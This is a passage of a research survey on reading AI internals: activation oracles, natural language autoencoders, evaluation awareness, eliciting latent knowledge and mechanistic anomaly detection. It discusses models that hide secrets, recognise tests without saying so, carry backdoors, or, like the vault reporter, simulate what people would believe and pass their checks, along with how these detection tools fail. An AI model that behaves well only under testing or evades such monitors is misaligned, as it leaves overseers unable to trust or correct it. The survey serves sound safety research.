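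Rewarding accuracy directly can help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a judge could verify against the text. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague, because a vague claim is rarely false. Applying it only in a short final stage made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. They also found that longer training could make an NLA less useful. Its descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems improved at first and then got worse, although the reconstructions kept improving.

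*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains the reconstructor to model the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, instead of making a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations that are always −1 or 1, with equal probability, and another fits a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so the ordinary loss does not reward telling them apart. In three families of models, modeling the whole distribution slowed the growth of invented claims and kept the gains in useful information.

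Oracles also don't indicate how certain their answers are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) recommends asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. For yes-or-no questions, the paper recommends comparing the probabilities of the two answers. One oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy at detecting sycophancy was 50%, no better than chance, but comparing the probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.83.

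### Answers from reconstructed text

A reader can also answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's state. Activations contain a lot of information about the input, so the reader might reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone with the text could. This is called *text inversion*.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a trained reader, or oracle, can recover information that is not in the text. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. With open-weight models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. The name alone does not reveal the answers, so the oracles must have recovered some of them from what the model learned in fine-tuning.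 They still missed most of the facts, although the models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions.

Bazzani and Mossing trained one version of an NLA on activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A baseline reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the version with descriptions reached about 0.8. An FVE in the usual range could therefore come largely from quotation.

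Their other tests are more encouraging. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of an old book. It usually guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions added information that the model could not report. But the verbaliser is also a language model, and it may have made inferences that the target model never made.

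The most demanding comparison tests whether a reader helps to predict behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Agents given oracles, NLAs or SAEs did no better than an agent that saw only the conversation, and changing the agent or its instructions did not help.

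One reason is that the tools usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. NLA outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that another reason may be that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The same tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted secrets, so a tool that can recover a planted secret may not be able to explain ordinary behaviour.

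### Blind spots that training creates

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training a reader on the model it will inspect can make the reader worse at finding what that model is hiding. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on a word game in which each copy hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained readers on activations from the original model, from a model hiding the same word as the one under test, and from a model hiding a different word. The table gives results for models that offered hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game.

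| Oracle trained on | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse any request about the secret, and the gaps were smaller for these models. An oracle's blind spot depends on the word it was trained on, not on the model it is reading. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher one to "moon", and the other oracle did the reverse. The oracle probably learned to disregard the hidden word because it was present throughout training but was hardly ever the answer to a question.

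The information was still inside the oracle. A probe on one of its late layers could identify the hidden word far better than chance. That alone is not conclusive, because the probe might be detecting which fine-tuned model the activations came from rather than the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva found stronger evidence by removing the weights that training had added to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, which partly restored the probability of the hidden word. The oracle seems to have learned to keep the word out of its answers.

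Training on the suspect model doesn't always have this effect. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive and still revealed that motive. But an auditor who gets no answer from a reader should repeat the question with a reader trained on the original model, and cross-check with a probe where labels exist.

### Does a model know it is being tested?

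*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because a model could behave well only during tests. Researchers usually measure it by looking for statements such as "this may be a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without writing this down. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

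Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unstated awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They described the activation at each of 50 random tokens from a response, and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any description. Small error rates matter under this rule, because a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, would flag about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of responses with no awareness. They therefore used ordinary coding sessions as a control, and the grader flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. The share of responses flagged exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

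Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It tended to fall, and never rose, when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered the model away from that representation.

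A reader that only detected test-like content would pass the same checks. Evaluations contain more of this content than ordinary conversations do, and rewriting them to be more realistic removes some of it. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it adds the concept of testing to the activations, where the reader could detect it even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested. The checks support a connection between the measure and evaluation awareness, but they don't show that any particular description is correct.

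In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tried to supply the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The symbol then serves as a label for each response.

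The symbol responds to what the prompt says about whether the model is being evaluated. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the prompt said that this was not an evaluation. On a set of harmful requests, its frequency rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. But it is an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had recognised as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where the original model had suspected an intention to test it (rank correlation −0.09). On tool-use tasks, it rarely appeared even when the prompt said that this was an evaluation, so its absence doesn't prove that the model was unaware of being evaluated.

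Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. All their tools came from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. Besides probes and oracles, they tested the *Jacobian lens*, which translates an activation into words using the average effect of the later layers. The figures are medians over four datasets for the best version of each tool, measured just before the model began to reason.

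| Tool | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

These modest scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. A copy of the original model with no oracle training reached 0.580 when they chose its best version the same way, so oracle training added little. One of the four datasets also had a shortcut, since the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A model might recognise a test only partway through its reasoning, which a reading taken at the start would miss, but later readings were generally no better.

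Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their results do not contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The two studies also set different tasks. A measure can be higher on average for evaluations than for ordinary use and still be unreliable for a single response. The symbol makes it possible to check reliability on single responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

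## Telling the right variable from one that agrees wherever people can check

Most of the methods so far depend at some point on cases that people can check. They have trouble telling apart two variables inside a model that agree on all of those cases and differ on the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. The AI then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

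Some of these plans might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way. We would like to train another network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's activations and report whether the diamond is really there. Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* expresses the predictor's own information about the diamond in human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

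| Case | Diamond there? | Translator | Simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a photograph in front of the camera, but it slips | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters give identical answers on every case that people label correctly, so any score that compares those answers with the labels, such as accuracy or AUROC, is the same for both. More labels of the same kind would not separate them. The usual remedy for a correlated variable is to collect cases where the two differ, but here people label those cases incorrectly. If 1% of the labels contain the mistake in the last row, the simulator agrees with all the labels and the translator with only 99%, so training would favour the simulator.

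A variable that seems to have the right meaning may still be the wrong one. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of trees. To predict what people write, a language model needs to track what people would call a tree, which includes good fakes. Whether something is actually a tree is less useful for this purpose, so the model may never learn it in a usable form. The predictor in the vault is a more promising case because it has to keep track of the theft. If the diamond's location is a natural latent, an accurate predictor must carry that information, but we still don't know where in the predictor to find it.

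### Proposed ways out

Christiano and colleagues judge a training method by its worst case. One person proposes a method, and another describes a possible predictor for which the method would produce a simulator. A counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not that it usually will.

Better labels are a first step, but they rule out only some of the wrong reporters. A trusted person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. These labels would penalise a reporter that answers as an ordinary onlooker would. But a reporter that checked for every trick a person could invent would also match these labels, yet miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training may find useful patterns faster than any assistant can explain them.

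Other proposals choose between the reporters using something besides the labels, which can't distinguish them. We could penalise complexity, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. However, the dictionary grows as the predictor gets larger and stranger, and the simulator does not. If the simulator always takes a million parameters and the translator takes a tenth as many as the predictor, the penalty favours the translator only when the predictor has fewer than ten million parameters.

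Penalising computation time is more promising because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do its own reasoning from the video. The penalty fails if matching people's labels takes little reasoning. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could make the simulator's task hard enough.

We could also penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late, since the theft happens before the final video. This could fail if a thief rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it might still be stolen. A reporter rewarded for answering early could therefore learn to say that the diamond is safe as soon as the camera is rigged.

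One way to detect a simulator is to check whether the reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one is visible, a simulator will report only the visible one, and people might notice the discrepancy. But a reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people apply. Contrast-consistent search has a similar weakness, because a person's beliefs about a statement and its negation are also opposites. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another. In one test, the correct choice between two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model wasn't told this, and the method did no better than guessing. Consistency alone could not identify a concept that wasn't already prominent in the model.

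In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, offered prizes for solutions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One winner, Abram Demski, proposed using interventions:

1. Find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that switches the reporter's answer about the diamond from "yes" to "no".
2. Make that change and rerun the later parts of the predictor.
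3. Ask the reporter other questions, and let a person judge whether the answers fit together.

If the reporter is a translator, the change should affect the diamond itself and have natural consequences, whereas a simulator requires a change to what a person would see, which should look stranger. The counterexample is a reporter that uses an unimportant part of the predictor's activations as a notepad. It simulates a person while the notepad looks normal, but treats any alteration as a coded message, such as "the diamond is gone", and then simulates a person who believes the message. Writing a message takes only a tiny change, so the search in step 1 will choose it, and all the later answers will be consistent. This resembles the dormant directions that can mislead activation patching.

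Another proposal is to train on labels from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does this by telling the model how good the oversight is during training, then asking it to act as if under an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had earlier objected that the model might learn how each grade of label is produced. It could then behave in any way at a grade that no real process produces, such as an ideal evaluator's. Despite these counterexamples, Christiano gave about even odds in 2021 that some method would work in every case.

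### Quirky models

To find out how often probes follow the wrong variable, researchers need models that give wrong answers in known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 *quirky* models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For addition, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 21 + 14 = 45 and rejects 21 + 14 = 35.

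A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either of two variables: the truth, or what the model is about to answer. The two agree on all of Alice's questions and differ on many of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the share of the gap that each probe recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

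The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's faulty labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

| Probe | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
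| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. When training and testing both used questions of every difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Results varied widely around the average, from 92% on the sentiment of reviews to 40% on science questions. Contrast-consistent search needs few labels and can therefore train on hard questions directly, but including those questions made it perform much worse.

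Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC exceeds chance by at least 95% as much as it does at the best layer. An investigator can apply this rule using only questions with trusted labels.

These results are good evidence that a probe can recover the truth from a model that gives false answers. But the experiment is easier than the vault because the model's answer forms late in the network, so a probe can avoid it by reading an earlier layer. A variable for what a person would believe might appear no later than the truth. Fine-tuning also rewarded the models for correct answers in Alice's prompts, which encouraged them to represent the truth.

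Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones works only if the two resemble each other. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes the hope that covert tampering in the vault may exploit the same unknown physics as visible tampering. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily other variables interfere. They trained a probe on simple statements comparing two numbers, then used it to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. They also tested unsupervised methods. Performance fell when the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. On political claims, most methods sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining the easy labels with an unsupervised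 search helped in some cases, but no technique was reliable.

We can sometimes learn more about what a model knows from its output than from its internal variables. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model finish it was the most effective technique in every setting. This technique would help less if the model finished the answer with what a person would believe.

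### Asking whether the reason has changed

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* does not require finding the variable for the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is almost certainly there. We treat whatever happens inside the predictor in these cases as the normal reason it predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. For a new plan, we check whether it makes this prediction for the same reason. We don't need to understand the reason, as long as a program can recognise when it no longer applies.

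Let f(x) be a property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the question is how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

we can attribute to the reasons that explain the variation in f on the trusted cases. This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model can process an unusual input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

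The trusted cases may include a little tampering that nobody noticed, so we choose a small number ε that is larger than the likely fraction of tampered cases. In the simplest version, each case has one of several separate reasons. A set of reasons is *plausibly good* if it explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. We flag a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it. The table gives two hypothetical collections of trusted cases.

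| Why the diamond appears safe | Many attempted thefts | Few attempted thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.94% |
| A defence stops the thief | 9.99% | 0.05% |
| The thief tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Suppose ε is 0.1%, so a plausibly good set has to explain 99.9% of cases. If there are many attempted thefts, such a set can leave out tampering but not successful defences, so the method flags tampering and lets defences pass. If there are few, "nobody tries to steal it" explains enough cases by itself, so the method flags successful defences as well as tampering. Lowering ε to 0.02% would fix this example, but only if we could be sure that tampering was that rare. If the trusted cases included no attempted thefts, no choice of ε would help.

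This is a serious drawback because an AI is most useful when it finds a defence that nobody has tried. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and asking why the two sensors agree. Normally they agree because both depend on the diamond. That remains true under a new defence, which works by keeping the diamond where it is. A thief who fakes both readings makes them agree for another reason. To apply this test, a program would need a precise definition of "reason", which the center did not yet have. It mentions causal scrubbing as a possible basis for one.

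### How accurate the detectors are

Existing detectors replace reasons with statistics. Mallen and colleagues took the outputs of probes on every layer as a list of numbers x and fitted a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to Alice's easy questions. Their anomaly score is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which measures how far x is from the average relative to the usual variation in each direction. If one number normally varies by 1 and an unrelated one by 0.1, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. In real use, an investigator would also have to set an alarm threshold, and one based on easy questions might flag hard questions that the model answers honestly.

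A detector could also have achieved that result by flagging unfamiliar names, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. Detection became worse or stayed about the same on every set of questions except one. The table gives average AUROCs for two models.

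| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Isolation of activations from their nearest neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| The same, using estimated effects of attention heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of SAE features never active on trusted cases | not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test cases also available | 0.936 | 0.791 |

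Most of the activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same questions, so running several of them adds little protection. Scores were close to perfect on much of the arithmetic but often near chance elsewhere. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.528 for sentiment, even though the model had learned Bob's rule for that task. Some other low scores are less informative because the model had barely learned to treat Bob differently.

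The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. We would expect this if the detectors respond to how the model produces an answer instead of whether the answer is wrong. The detectors could also still be responding to something about the names, since fine-tuning had taught the models which names were Bob-like.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model handles a new input by the same mechanism as trusted examples. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they record the loss on a trusted example and the loss on the new input, counting the model's original answer to the new input as correct. If the same mechanism produces both answers, the two losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation over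 the trusted examples, and a low score flags the input as anomalous. They compare losses instead of activations because an attacker can make harmful processing produce normal-looking activations.

They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, responses that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a secret trigger. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely on weight changes that barely affect how the model handles ordinary inputs, so the losses diverge. On a standard set of image backdoors, the method's defence score averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including some designed to hide from activation-based detectors.

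Backdoors are a favourable test because the attacker adds a separate mechanism to a model that already works. But in the vault, the predictor might use the same general knowledge of physics for a real diamond and a fake one. The method also detects harmless images of an unfamiliar kind. Keenan and colleagues present this as another use for the method, but in the vault it could cause a false alarm whenever the AI proposes a new, harmless plan.
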